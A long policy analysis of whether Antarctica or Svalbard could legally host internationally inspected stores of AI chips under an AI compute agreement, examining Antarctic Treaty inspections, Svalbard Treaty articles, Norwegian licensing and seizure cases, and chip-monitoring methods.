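The states with inspection rights are not necessarily those that would join an AI agreement. Canada, Belarus and Türkiye cannot appoint observers because they still lack consultative status, while Bulgaria and Uruguay could each send a team into a site that the United States and China had built for themselves. Owners of secret AI models would not want 29 governments to have a right of entry. Article VII also leaves unclear how far access to "equipment" extends. An inspector could plausibly demand to see inside a server cabinet, but the text gives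 no right to copy data, remove a chip or leave a camera behind.

An international inspectorate would not fit easily into this system, because observers act for their own governments. According to CSIS, the American negotiators insisted on a right to inspect alone after bad experiences with multinational inspections during the Korean War. Article 14 of the Madrid Protocol later allowed the annual meeting to appoint its own observers, but it had never done so, according to a French comment in the Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting's *Report of the Intersessional Contact Group on Inspections in Antarctica* (2017).

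Article VII also requires parties to give advance notice of their expeditions, their stations and any military personnel or equipment they plan to bring. A government would have to declare a chip facility as a station. It would have to declare the chips only if it regarded them as military equipment, and doing so would undermine its claim that the facility was peaceful. If it considered them civilian, this article would not require it to say how many it was bringing.

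Parties often neglect even these modest duties. Since 2012 they have been supposed to file their notices in a shared electronic system. CSIS found that by 2023 only 10 of the 29 Consultative Parties had submitted an annual report in each of the previous ten years. China filed none between 2017 and 2022, and almost no party reports its military personnel and equipment. This record suggests that many governments would also fall behind on the MIRI draft's 90-day updates to the chip register unless someone kept checking.

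### How often anyone inspects

According to CSIS, the treaty secretariat counts 60 inspections from 1961 to early 2024, about one a year for the whole continent. Each inspection is a tour by one team, which often visits several sites. New Zealand made the first in 1963, at two American stations. The United States has made the most, 17 by the secretariat's count, although the official announcement in HSToday's *U.S. Government Team Conducts Inspections in Antarctica* called the 2020 tour the fifteenth. The United Kingdom has made eight but covered 138 sites, more than any other country. China has made two, in 1990 and 2015.

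More countries take part than before. Twelve carried out inspections in the treaty's first three decades, and 22 in the next three. But claimant states mostly inspect within their own claims, and Argentina and Chile have never inspected outside theirs. The 2017 meeting paper lists dozens of sites that nobody had inspected since the Madrid Protocol took effect in 1998, including these stations:

| Station | Operator | Opened | Last inspection as of 2017 |
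|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrano II | Argentina | 1955 | 1982 |
| Dumont d'Urville | France | 1956 | 1994 |
| Mirny | Russia | 1956 | 1994 |
| Progress | Russia | 1989 | never |
| Kunlun | China | 2009 | never |

All of these except Kunlun operate all year. Some of the other sites on the list are small huts or mothballed camps, and Australia argued in the same paper that inspectors should spend their limited resources on the larger stations.

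Press and McGee attribute the gaps mainly to logistics, since reaching most of the continent takes expensive ships and aircraft and the weather often interferes. Inspectors frequently depend on other countries for transport and lodging. The Australian Antarctic Division's *Australian Antarctic Treaty Inspections 2020* (2020) describes how a four-person team flew in on an American aircraft and used Italian helicopters. At Molodezhnaya, a large Russian station that nobody had inspected on the ground since 1983, the team stayed as guests of the Russian expedition they were inspecting. The visit lasted from 25 January to 2 February, partly because of the weather.

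Aerial observation is cheaper but shows less. Australian observers had already viewed Molodezhnaya from the air in January 2010, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Treaty inspections*. An overflight might reveal the power plant and waste heat of a working site, but almost nothing about a cold store except that the building was still there.

An inspection finding has no automatic consequences. Under the Madrid Protocol, the inspecting party sends its report to the inspected party for comment and then circulates it to all other parties. The next annual meeting considers the report, which then becomes public. In the 2017 paper, Argentina stressed that an inspector's recommendations are only one party's opinion. Most governments that commented wanted some way to check whether inspected states had acted on the recommendations, and Norway suggested a formal process for actual breaches.

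This procedure is too slow for AI. A wait of several months may be acceptable for a leaking fuel tank, but not for a breakout. American officials inspected four countries' stations in January 2026, and the parties "welcomed" their report in Hiroshima in May, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan. Walters (2026), in *Antarctica’s ‘Ice Curtain’ actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released*, writes that the Hiroshima minutes were released within a month, possibly the fastest release yet.

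### The 2020 inspections of Inexpressible Island

In the 2017–18 season, China began building a station on Inexpressible Island, on the Ross Sea coast that New Zealand claims. Two teams inspected the site early in 2020.

Australian inspectors came first, on the afternoon of 5 January. They found 21 people living in a group of converted containers that China had put up in about three weeks. Six of the residents were scientists, ten handled logistics and operations, and five were studying the site for a permanent station. The inspectors toured the accommodation, generators and waste store, and the staff answered all their questions. In their report, the inspectors judged the facility consistent with peaceful use. China did not comment on the report.

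The American team came in February aboard the *Polar Star*. The United States had sent the other parties the inspectors' names in December but had not told them where the team was going. The inspectors also needed an environmental permit to enter specially protected areas, and their request had to be published. The notice in the Federal Register (2019) listed areas as far apart as Terre Adélie and King George Island, so readers could learn little from it about where the team would go.

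About 36 hours before reaching its first stop, South Korea's Jang Bogo station, the team notified all three stations it planned to inspect. The treaty does not require this notice, which CSIS describes as a courtesy that avoids disrupting work and reduces the risk of a transport emergency. The inspectors included national security specialists from the State Department and the Coast Guard, and experts on polar operations and the environment. They had access to every part of the Chinese site and found no weapons, military equipment or explosives. They had not told New Zealand about the visit, which underlined that a territorial claim cannot block an inspection.

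Both teams still found things to improve. The Australians warned that the site's rubber fuel hoses and single-skinned tanks increased the risk of spills. The Americans worried mainly that an emergency at the Chinese, Italian or South Korean station would draw on McMurdo's limited resources, so they encouraged the Chinese staff to communicate more with their neighbours. China had also not submitted the final environmental evaluation for its permanent station. The Americans "strongly encouraged" it to do so in their report, and China complied in October 2021. Inspectors' recommendations can therefore have an effect even though inspectors cannot enforce them, at least when complying is easy.

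The permanent station, Qinling, opened in February 2024, four years after both teams had left. Bremmer (2023) had warned in *The Risk Report* that the finished site would include a satellite ground station that China could use for science or for espionage. The 2020 inspectors saw a temporary camp and could not have assessed equipment that China had not yet installed. The next American inspection was in January 2026. Muntean (2026), in *The United States Staying the Course in Antarctica*, describes it as a surprise visit to stations in the Larsemann Hills, which are more than 2,500 kilometres from Qinling.

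The 2020 reports also differ on whether Jang Bogo used military personnel to support its activities. The Australians recorded none, but the Americans found some there about a month later. Their presence broke no rule, and the staff may have changed between the visits. Still, inspectors who spend one morning at a station have to take much of what they are told on trust.

A notice period of 36 hours would be far too long for a working site. At the MIRI draft's rate of 989 × 10¹² operations per second for each H100, the number of chips needed to reach the prohibited 10²⁴ operations in 36 hours, or 129,600 seconds, is:

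10²⁴ ÷ (989 × 10¹² × 129,600) ≈ 7,800

A site with 7,800 H100s could therefore complete a prohibited training run between the warning and the inspectors' arrival. With 1,000 chips, the same run would take about 12 days, still much shorter than the usual gap between inspections.

### Equipment with two uses

Satellite ground stations are probably the closest Antarctic parallel to AI chips, because the same antenna can receive pictures of sea ice or of warships. Many observation satellites pass near the poles on every orbit, so an antenna in Antarctica can contact them much more often than one near the equator. OSW's *Krill, space and the race for the seventh continent* (2026), from a Polish government-funded research centre, says that China's Antarctic facilities play an important role in its rivalry with the United States in space. Other countries have such equipment too. The U.S. State Department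 lists a German satellite receiving station among the sites its inspectors visited in 2006, and McMurdo houses ground equipment for American satellite networks.

Some academics and think tanks argue that Antarctic inspections cannot detect dual-use technology or covert militarisation, a criticism that Press and McGee report but choose not to debate. The critics seem to be right about the technical problem. An inspector can measure an antenna and see where it points, but its data may be encrypted and its users may be in Beijing or Virginia. CSIS recommends that the United States at least compile what is already known about telescopes, satellite equipment and any future submarine cables, and perhaps ask for more detailed declarations. Governments would then know what equipment is in Antarctica, but not how their rivals use it.

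AI chips reveal even less about their use than antennas, which have to point at something. A rack of processors looks the same whether it is being used to design a medicine or to train a banned model. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, contrasts this with chemical weapons. Sarin has no civilian use, so inspectors only have to establish that it is present. With AI, they would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, which some older inspection procedures did not require.

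### What it would take to monitor the chips

Inspectors at a cold store would mostly need to make sure that no chips leave. Scher and Thiergart describe a low-tech method that could start immediately, in which inspectors visit a site, count the chips and install security cameras. They could record each chip's identifier on arrival, lock the chips in cabinets with numbered seals, and check the seals on later visits. Article VII would give inspectors access to the building to count the chips, but it would not entitle them to put seals on another country's property.

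The right of inspection might not get inspectors through a locked door. When an Australian team visited Germany's Gondwana Station in January 2020, Germany had already told them that it was empty and locked for the season. They examined the outside and looked at some of the equipment through the windows. Nobody had anything to hide there, but an unstaffed cold store would also be locked, with nobody inside to open it.

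Occasional checks would also miss small thefts. Suppose a store held 265,000 H100s, eight to a server, or about 33,000 servers. If one server in a hundred had disappeared, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have a 95 per cent chance of noticing (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). But one per cent of the store is 2,650 chips, and the MIRI draft sets its limit for an undeclared cluster at 16, which is two servers. To have the same chance of noticing that two servers were missing, inspectors would have to check about 78 per cent of the servers, so it would be easier to watch the exits.

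The United States and the Soviet Union stationed inspectors at each other's factories under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Rival governments can therefore accept permanent inspectors at sensitive factories, although the inspectors at Votkinsk only had to look for missiles, which are much bigger than chips.

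A working site would also need checks on what the chips were computing. Scher and Thiergart describe a system in which the operator records every job and inspectors verify enough of them to show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a prohibited training run. Inspectors could rerun some of the declared jobs in a data centre that all sides trusted. Power readings might help to classify the rest, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that these readings alone would work against a government determined to cheat.

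They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry the text that a finished model reads and writes, but not the much larger amount of data the group would have to exchange to join a big training run elsewhere. If an Antarctic site had only a satellite connection, outsiders would already have difficulty using it in a distributed training run. Inspectors would still have to make sure that nobody connected the groups inside the building.

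In principle, a secure processor next to each chip could automatically save snapshots of its memory and compare them with the declared work. Both would sit in an enclosure that destroyed the chip if anyone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart think one version could be ready for existing chips within two years. They also expect interviews and whistleblower protection to be effective, but most of their other proposals need years of development. Article VII provides for none of these measures. It does not even give observers a right to question staff, though station leaders have usually been happy to talk.

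### National inspectors and permanent monitoring

Antarctica's lack of permanent monitoring is consistent with its reliance on national inspectors, who use remote monitoring less often than international institutions do. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015, using a database from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. Two-party treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time, while treaties with more members used inspectors from an international institution 47.4 per cent of the time. These institutions used remote monitoring, such as cameras and electronic seals, eight or nine times as often as national inspectors did. The Antarctic Treaty has 58 members but relies on national inspectors, and it has no permanent cameras or seals.

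The database records what negotiators wrote into treaties, not how well the inspections worked. Institutions may also use more cameras only because they often deal with nuclear sites, where there is a declared stock of material to film. But a chip store would have a declared stock too, so the comparison is useful either way. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. No informal group of national inspectors could do anything similar in Antarctica.

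Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore propose a new AI inspectorate that would rely mainly on continuous monitoring and visit sites when something looks wrong. Staffing it would be difficult, partly because of pay. They estimate that international arms inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. Inspectors posted to Antarctica would also have to spend months there.

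### What an AI agreement could take from Article VII

The access rules would be worth copying almost word for word. Article VII opens everything in the area to inspection, including deliveries, and lets a government inspect without a vote or an accusation. Removing the need for an accusation matters because states hesitate to accuse one another. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that formal challenge inspections tend to go unused when the suspected violator has a powerful ally. In Antarctica, governments avoid this problem by treating surprise visits as routine. Before the first American inspection in 1964, Secretary of State Dean Rusk reminded the team that every country active on the continent had been friendly and cooperative.

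The rules also set a precedent. The Soviet Union accepted on-site inspections in Antarctica while refusing them elsewhere. Herman Phleger, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate that the Antarctic inspections would provide practical experience for later agreements. Press and McGee think they did, and trace the inspections in the 1987 missile treaty and the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention back to Article VII. Governments could likewise use a small store of AI chips to practise counting and sealing before they trusted the method with their main data centres, though they could do this anywhere.

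Article VII inspections would not be enough to monitor a chip store because they lack permanence, technical checks and enforcement. The treaty does not stop the governments behind the store from agreeing among themselves to install cameras or station inspectors there. They might argue that Article VII already permits resident inspectors, since it sets no limit on the length of a visit, though nobody seems to have tested this. But the monitoring would then come mainly from the AI agreement, and it would work just as well outside Antarctica, for example in Nevada.

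Antarctica would add only one thing, a right of entry that is hard to revoke. North Korea could expel the IAEA's inspectors from its own territory, but a state running a chip store in Antarctica could not lawfully refuse observers from any of the other 28 Consultative Parties, even if the AI agreement had collapsed. In practice, the right would be weakest in winter, when few inspectors could reach the site, and a state that was ready to seize the chips might refuse them entry anyway. Svalbard's treaty has no inspection system, so foreign inspectors there would need Norway's permission.

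## What the Svalbard Treaty lets Norway do

Norway is sovereign over Svalbard. Its police patrol the islands, its courts hear disputes there, and it owns nearly all the land. Rival powers that kept AI chips there would have to rely on the Svalbard Treaty, which limits how Norway may treat foreigners. Most of those limits stop Norway from favouring one nationality over another, and few prohibit an action outright.

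### Why Norway got the islands

Before 1920 no state owned or governed Svalbard, and people from several countries hunted and mined there. From 1910 to 1914 Norway, Sweden and Russia tried to set up an international government for the islands (Jensen 2020, *The Svalbard Treaty and Norwegian Sovereignty*). Their plan would have left the islands ownerless and put a commission in charge, with the three countries taking turns as chair. Germany demanded more influence, which Russia opposed, and the United States disliked rule by three neighbours. The First World War ended the talks.

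In 1919 Norway told the peace conference in Paris that international administration of Svalbard was unworkable, and asked for the islands. Sweden and the Netherlands preferred a mandate from the League of Nations. A commission with members from the United States, Japan, Italy, France and the United Kingdom unanimously backed Norway. Under the commission's plan, Norway would govern, and foreigners would keep the rights they had when no country owned the land.

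This history is discouraging for anyone planning an internationally governed chip site. The governments concerned could not agree on joint rule over a few coal mines and settled for rule by one country, the then neutral Norway, under conditions. Norway has been a member of NATO since 1949.

### The bargain, article by article

In Article 1 of *The Svalbard Treaty* (1920), the parties recognise Norway's "full and absolute sovereignty" over the archipelago, subject to the rest of the treaty. According to Jensen, the adjectives only emphasise that this is ordinary sovereignty, of the kind Norway has over Oslo. The one difference is that Norway would need the other parties' consent to transfer any of it, because they agreed to recognise only Norwegian sovereignty. Norway therefore could not cede a plot of land to an international AI agency on its own.

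Article 2 gives ships and nationals of all the parties equal rights to hunt and fish. It also lets Norway protect plants and animals, as long as the rules apply equally to everyone. Norway has used this power to turn much of Svalbard into national parks and nature reserves.

Article 3 matters most for a chip facility. It gives the parties' nationals equal access to Svalbard's waters, fjords and ports, and lets them carry on maritime, industrial, mining and commercial operations "on a footing of absolute equality". Renting out computing power is surely a commercial operation, and storing chips for a fee probably is too. But the article only guarantees equal treatment, and businesses must observe local laws. Norway could therefore ban data centres for everyone, but if it licensed an American one, it would need a reason other than nationality to refuse a Chinese one.

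Two other clauses of Article 3 could conflict with an AI agreement. One forbids monopolies "for any enterprise whatever", so giving a single operator the exclusive right to hold chips on Svalbard might breach it. The other forbids heavier restrictions on exporting goods to one treaty party than on exporting similar goods to another. Read literally, it would stop Norway from letting chips leave Svalbard for California while refusing a licence to send the same chips to Shanghai. Norway would probably reply that export controls concern security, not trade. But the treaty has no security exception, so it would be safer for the parties to an AI agreement to settle the point in advance.

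Article 7 requires equal treatment in acquiring and using property, and allows expropriation only for public utility and with proper compensation. Article 8 limits taxes to what the administration of Svalbard needs and requires Norway to spend the money there. It also required Norway to write mining regulations and send the draft to the other parties three months before the regulations took effect. If any party had proposed changes, a commission of all the parties could have decided on them by majority vote. This is the treaty's only procedure for collective decisions, and it covers only mining.

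Article 9 limits military use, and Norway and Russia disagree about how far it goes.

### Who has these rights, and who checks

The United States signed the treaty in 1920, China joined in 1925, and the Soviet Union joined in 1935. A list from May 2016 names 43 parties, including South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and Saudi Arabia, but not Taiwan. The United Arab Emirates has since joined, as RCI (2026), Canada's international broadcaster, reported in April. The Gulf states that are buying AI chips therefore have the same commercial rights on Svalbard as the other parties, although they have no vote in Antarctica.

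North Korea is also a party to the treaty. Lissy (2026), in *North Korea's Arctic Gambit*, suggests that its accession may create room for future activity in the Arctic. The treaty would not let Norway turn away a North Korean customer of a commercial chip facility because of its nationality. United Nations sanctions would give Norway a separate legal reason to refuse, and Jensen holds that the Security Council's coercive powers extend to Svalbard.

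The treaty creates no inspectors, regular meetings or secretariat. The Norwegian Government's *Frameworks and policy instruments* confirms that Norway's Immigration Act does not apply on Svalbard. A Chinese official who suspected that someone was training a banned model at a site there could therefore visit Longyearbyen without a visa, though most flights go through mainland Norway, which does require one. But even with equal access under the treaty, the official would have no more right to enter the building than a tourist. In Antarctica, Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty would give a Chinese observer a right to go in.

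### Licences for satellite ground stations

Norway's treatment of satellite ground stations is the best guide to how it might treat a chip facility. The largest station, SvalSat, has more than a hundred antennas on a mountain plateau near Longyearbyen. *Satellite communication*, by the Norwegian communications authority (Nkom), describes the procedure. Nkom licenses each station, and an operator must apply again to add antennas. Nkom then supervises the stations with help from the Governor of Svalbard and the Norwegian Polar Institute. It also licenses Norway's ground station in Antarctica.

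The rules forbid using the stations for specifically military purposes, and Norway has enforced this against its allies. In 2022 Nkom rejected applications to use SvalSat for an American satellite and a Turkish one. According to Frontier India's *Amid hidden militarization charges, Norway rejects Svalbard satellite station’s military use*, these were its first refusals there in over ten years. The American satellite carried an instrument for photographing clouds, but the US Air Force was paying for it. Nkom had earlier stopped an American company from using the Antarctic station. This record could somewhat reassure both the Chinese and the American users of a chip site.

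The dispute over SvalSat is about how data is used after it leaves the station. Armed forces use civilian weather data every day, so critics in Russia and Norway say the station serves military ends. When the Norwegian regulator, Nkom, issues licences, it mainly assesses the satellite and its purpose, because it cannot trace every image to its final user.

AI chips would make the problem worse. A satellite usually does the same job for years, but a site running AI chips could change its workload within minutes, so a licence based on the operator's stated purpose would give little assurance without continuous checks. A site that only stored the chips, switched off, would be easier to license.

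Norway also requires permission to use radio frequencies, except those covered by a general authorisation, according to the Research Council of Norway's *Research permissions and relevant bodies*. Article 4 of the treaty lets landowners run wireless stations for their own private business, but a chip company would probably be a tenant. *Russian Radio Station in Svalbard Halt Broadcasts Over Missing Norwegian Licence* (Ophaug, 2026) reports that Maya, a Russian station in Barentsburg, had to stop its FM broadcasts when the authorities found that it had no licence. Its application for one was still on hold in October. Norway could put pressure on a working chip site in the same way, by withholding permission for its satellite link.

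### Land and research

A company could not easily avoid the Norwegian state by buying land. According to Jensen, private and foreign owners, including the Russian state coal company Trust Arktikugol, hold less than one per cent of Svalbard. In May 2024 the owners of Søre Fagerfjord, about 60 square kilometres of land in the south-west, offered it for sale at €300 million. RCI called it the last private land on Svalbard in a headline. The owners' lawyer spoke of Chinese interest. That July the government blocked the sale, saying that the owners could not sell without its approval and that the wrong buyer might threaten Norwegian interests.

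The government relied on national security law, which Norway had extended to Svalbard in 2013. Article 7 would have made it awkward to forbid sales only to Chinese buyers. Requiring approval for any sale is formally neutral, even if the requirement is widely understood to be aimed at them. Norway could use the same method to keep out a chip facility it distrusted.

Foreign scientists have weaker rights than foreign businesses. Article 5 provides for a later convention on research, but no state has ever proposed negotiating one. The equal-treatment rule in Article 3 does not mention research. Norway therefore claims the right to set its own conditions for research, though Jensen notes that some states, including China, think the rule covers it too.

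Norway tightened its conditions in October 2026, without banning Chinese research, through a new strategy for Ny-Ålesund, the international research settlement where China has its Yellow River Station. Researchers there must have adequate Norwegian or English skills and label their equipment, according to Edvardsen (2026), in *New Norwegian Strategy for Ny-Ålesund Research Station*. Teige (2026), in *China’s Svalbard Data Talks Face Norway’s Rules*, adds that the strategy covers access, openness and research security, and calls for checks on whether particular transfers need export licences.

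The rules in Antarctica favour science, but a chip facility on Svalbard would be better off classed as a business. A commercial operator could invoke Article 3 against discrimination, while a research institute would depend more on conditions that Norway sets and can change.

### The arrest of the *Professor Molchanov*

The hardest recent test of the treaty began with a Ukrainian claim against Russia. In 2023 an arbitration tribunal in The Hague ordered Russia to pay the Ukrainian state energy company Naftogaz $4.2 billion, plus interest and costs, for assets it had lost in Crimea. Norway recognised the award as enforceable. Naftogaz then looked for Russian property in Norway and found the *Professor Molchanov*, a research vessel that also supplied the Russian settlements on Svalbard.

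Sysselmesteren på Svalbard's *Har tatt arrest i russisk skip* (2026), a notice from the Governor's office, reports that the district court for Nord-Troms granted Naftogaz the arrest of the Russian ship on 31 August. The Governor, who is also the local enforcement officer, carried it out at the quay in Barentsburg on 2 September. The ship had to stay there until the Governor or the court decided otherwise. The Governor promised to work with Arktikugol to look after the crew and passengers.

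Russia summoned the Norwegian ambassador. Its officials made several complaints, and they do not all rest on the same law:

- Arktikugol thought the arrest might breach the right of access in Article 3.
- Aleksei Chekunkov, the minister for the Arctic, called the *Professor Molchanov* a "sovereign" vessel that belonged to the state weather service, in remarks that Pravda Severa, a newspaper in northern Russia, reported.
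- The foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, described the arrest as a planned action to limit Russia's presence on Svalbard, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

Norwegian specialists rejected the treaty argument. *Russian Ship Arrested on Svalbard* (Bye, 2026) quotes Øystein Jensen: "Article 3 grants the right to equal treatment, not immunity from Norwegian law enforcement." His colleague Andreas Østhagen said more broadly that the treaty does not override Norwegian law. They seem to be right about Article 3, which makes business on Svalbard subject to local laws.

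Chekunkov's separate argument relies on the general rule that one state's courts should not seize another state's property when it serves a public, non-commercial purpose. The court has not settled that argument. On 28 October it dismissed Arktikugol's challenge because the company did not own the ship and its charter had expired on 15 October. Zagore (2026), in *Professor Molchanov to remain under arrest*, reports that the court ordered Arktikugol to pay 2,882,000 kroner in costs and pointed out that the Russian state could still ask for the ship's release. Arktikugol could appeal.

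Zagore mentions reports that, besides the ship, Naftogaz had secured the seizure of a Russian tourist centre in Longyearbyen, 62 snowmobiles and 15 cars. In May, the former shareholders of the oil company Yukos had tried to attach four Russian properties on Svalbard, including the whole of Barentsburg. *Legal and Literal Attachment* (Morgan, 2026) explains that the same court treated the Russian state as the real owner, although Arktikugol held the title, but refused the attachment because of the properties' cultural value.

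AI chips have no cultural value, and they are worth far more than snowmobiles. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the Narvik data centre at $3.5 billion, which is close to the size of the Naftogaz award. A government that deposited chips on Svalbard would risk losing them to a creditor over a debt unrelated to AI. Holding the chips through a company might not protect them, since the court disregarded Arktikugol's title in May.

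The Norwegian government did not start the case, and the Governor's office maintained that it was not a party to it. That may do little to reassure Moscow, but it shows that the danger to the chips would come through the courts. A minister's promise to leave the chips alone would not bind a Norwegian judge, so depositors would need an immunity that the courts had to apply.

### Norwegian and Russian readings of Article 9

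Under Article 9, Norway may not create or allow any naval base on Svalbard or build any fortification there, and the islands "may never be used for warlike purposes". The article does not define these terms.

Norway reads Article 9 as a short list of prohibitions. On this view, set out by Jensen, Svalbard is not "demilitarised" in the legal sense, and Norway, but no other state, may carry out military activities that the article does not mention. Norwegian warships may therefore visit, and Norway may defend the islands against attack. Jensen thinks it questionable, however, whether Norway could use the islands in wartime to defend the mainland.

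Russia reads the article as closer to a general ban. It has protested against visits by Norwegian warships, and in the spring of 2025 it accused Norway and NATO of drawing Svalbard into military planning. Russia pointed to installations with both civilian and military uses (Mosebach 2026, *Svalbard er norsk, men ikke som resten av Norge*). The same year, Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre stressed that NATO's security guarantees cover Svalbard, and 34 parliamentarians from 17 NATO countries later visited.

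Some Western writers also read the treaty's military limits broadly. Mosebach, a planner who has taught courses on Svalbard, argues that the words "naval base" and "fortification" describe the military installations of 1920 and should now be read according to their purpose. Mosebach also cites the Norwegian lawyer Geir Ulfstein, whose 1995 book calls the islands both demilitarised and neutralised. On political grounds, Mosebach warns that even if Norway has legal room for more military activity, using all of it could waste trust that took a century to build. *Why Norway and Finland Should Preserve Two of Europe's Most Important Demilitarized Zones* (Peifer 2026) urges Norway to keep Svalbard's current status.

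A store of switched-off chips would probably be lawful on either reading of the treaty if civilians ran it and Norwegian police guarded it. It would not be a naval base, and the chips would not be used for war while they were off. As in Antarctica, though, heavy defences could make the building look like a fortification. Even Norway's reading allows only Norway to carry out military activity there, so foreign soldiers could not guard the store, and the United States and China would have to leave armed protection to Norway, a NATO member.

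Whether a working site complied with Article 9 would again depend on its workload. Norway's ban on military satellite traffic suggests that Norway would also use licences to exclude military customers. Russia might still object that a site with a civilian workload could later serve NATO, an objection it already makes to other dual-use installations.

Nobody has the authority to decide between the two readings, and in practice Norway acts on its own. The Soviet Union objected when Norway planned an airport on Svalbard, and Norway opened it in 1975 anyway. If Norway wanted a chip facility, a Russian protest under Article 9 would not stop construction, but the dispute could still keep Russia out of the AI agreement that the facility was meant to serve.

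### A registry with equal inspections

Norway could reduce suspicion by showing everyone what is on the islands. In *Time to Strengthen the 1920 Svalbard Treaty* (2026), Troy Bouffard, who teaches Arctic security at the University of Alaska Fairbanks, proposes a registry of technical infrastructure, with registration and inspections that apply equally to all. He thinks the treaty's main weakness is that it has no means of enforcement beyond the Norwegian administration. It also has no clause for revoking a party's rights. Foreign states can therefore use their equal access to build up equipment and contacts that might help them in a later conflict.

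Many Norwegians regard rewriting the treaty as dangerous, and the proposal avoids doing so. Bouffard recalls asking Willy Østreng, a former director of the Fridtjof Nansen Institute near Oslo, in 2015 why Norway did not simply update the treaty. A Russian deputy prime minister had just caused a stir by landing on Svalbard unannounced. Østreng answered that Norway needed the norms built up under the treaty over a century, and that any change could undo decades of work.

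Two earlier disputes with Moscow support Østreng's view. In 1944 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed joint Norwegian–Soviet rule over Svalbard and asked for Bear Island, its southernmost island. Norway was in a weak position and offered amendments that included joint defence, and it did not manage to end the talks until 1947. In 2020 the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, complained about nature reserves, the fishing zone, deportations and limits on Russian helicopters, and asked for talks. Norway refused to discuss the management of its own territory with Russia. It would find it harder to refuse if it had itself reopened the treaty to add an article on AI chips.

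Norway could probably set up a registry by ordinary regulation, since it already licenses antennas. The case for registering data centres is at least as strong as the case for registering ground stations. Norway could also fine operators that failed to register, whereas nobody can fine the Antarctic parties that neglect their declarations. A rule that applied equally to everyone would still burden Russia most, because it has the largest foreign settlement, and Russia might call the rule another attempt to push it out.

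The registry would help Norway more than the users of a chip facility. If Norwegian officials carried out the inspections, Washington and Beijing would have to rely on Norway's word about the chips. The MIRI draft calls for inspectors who answer to the whole coalition. Norway could invite them to Svalbard, either on its own or under an AI agreement, but the 1920 treaty would not protect that invitation.

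### What a chip operator would face in Longyearbyen

Norway could refuse a chip facility without mentioning AI. The state could decline to lease the land, or the authorities could refuse a permit under the Svalbard Environmental Protection Act. They would have to apply the same standard to a Norwegian applicant.

They could also point to conditions in Longyearbyen. In its 2024 white paper, the Norwegian Ministry of Justice and Public Security counted just under 2,600 people in the town, some 930 of them foreigners, and described services and infrastructure as under pressure. Jonassen reports in *A New Svalbard* (2026) that critical infrastructure and buildings there are due for renewal in the coming years. Terje Aunevik, who chairs the local council, worries that residents will experience the town only as "a noisy construction site". A large data centre would compete with the renewal work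 for workers, housing and harbour space.

Security has become a bigger part of local government too. *Governor of Svalbard* (Edvardsen, 2026) reports that Lars Fause, who is leaving after almost six years as Governor, had not expected public security and preparedness to dominate the job. A chip store would add to that work. The Governor is the chief of police and handles rescue and environmental protection with a small staff. Norway would have to send more people before it could guard billions of dollars' worth of processors.

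If Norway welcomed the facility, it could set conditions on ownership records, workloads and access for inspectors. It would first have to check which of its laws applied. Under the Svalbard Act of 1925, Norwegian private law, criminal law and court procedure apply on the islands automatically, but other public law applies only if Norway decides to extend it. Norway might therefore have to extend a mainland statute on data centres or export controls before it bound an operator in Longyearbyen. Norway can do this alone, and it has been extending more and more laws to the islands.

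Taxes would probably be low. Norway sets separate rates for Svalbard, and the revenue doesn't cover what the state spends there. Norway could use a chip operator's taxes to fill that gap, but Article 8 would stop it from raising them further to benefit the mainland. This limit might appeal to depositors, because Norway could not tax away a growing share of the facility's value once moving out had become expensive.

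Norwegian police could search the building under ordinary criminal procedure, as they could in Tromsø. For an American or Chinese owner of secret AI models, this is a serious drawback of a working site, since an investigator might lawfully copy data that the owner would never show an inspector. A sealed cold store would hold fewer secrets, but a search could still break the seals that other governments relied on.

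Norway could also close the facility, by withdrawing a licence for breach of its terms or by changing the law for everyone. It could even take the chips under Article 7, which permits expropriation for public utility with proper compensation. A Norwegian government might well argue that keeping the chips out of the wrong hands met that test. Money would not adequately compensate a depositor that wanted its computing power back, especially if a rival still had its chips.

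A depositor who thought Norway had broken the treaty would have few places to bring a complaint. The treaty does not designate a court to settle disputes. Norway accepts the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, but only towards states that also accept it, and the United States, China and Russia do not. Each of these three powers, the most likely to care about the chips, could do little more than protest unless that power accepted the court's jurisdiction or Norway agreed to a case after the dispute arose.

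## How Norway keeps the seed vault, and what other polar stores show

Norway already looks after property on Svalbard for institutions whose governments distrust one another. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, in a mountain near Longyearbyen, holds boxes from the United States, Russia, Ukraine and both Koreas, and Norway has promised not to open them. That promise is part of a short contract with the Norwegian agriculture ministry. The contract's terms suit seeds much better than processors, although anyone proposing a chip store on the islands would probably cite the vault as a precedent.

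### Who owns and runs the vault

In 1984, before the vault existed, the Nordic Gene Bank, which kept seeds for the five Nordic countries, put a steel container of backup samples in an abandoned part of a Svalbard coal mine. The permafrost held them at −3 to −4°C without machinery. Other genebanks (institutions that conserve seeds for breeders and researchers) took an interest in this cheap solution, and in 2004 Norway offered to build a version for the whole world. Asdal (2025), the vault's coordinator, tells this history in *The Svalbard Global Seed Vault*.

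The vault opened in February 2008. Its concrete entrance is 130 metres above sea level, and an 80-metre tunnel leads from it to a hall and three storage chambers under 40 to 60 metres of rock. Permafrost keeps the rock a few degrees below freezing, and machines cool the chambers to −18°C, the standard temperature for long-term seed storage. The vault has room for 4.5 million samples. The first chamber was full by 2020, and the third was still empty at the start of 2025.

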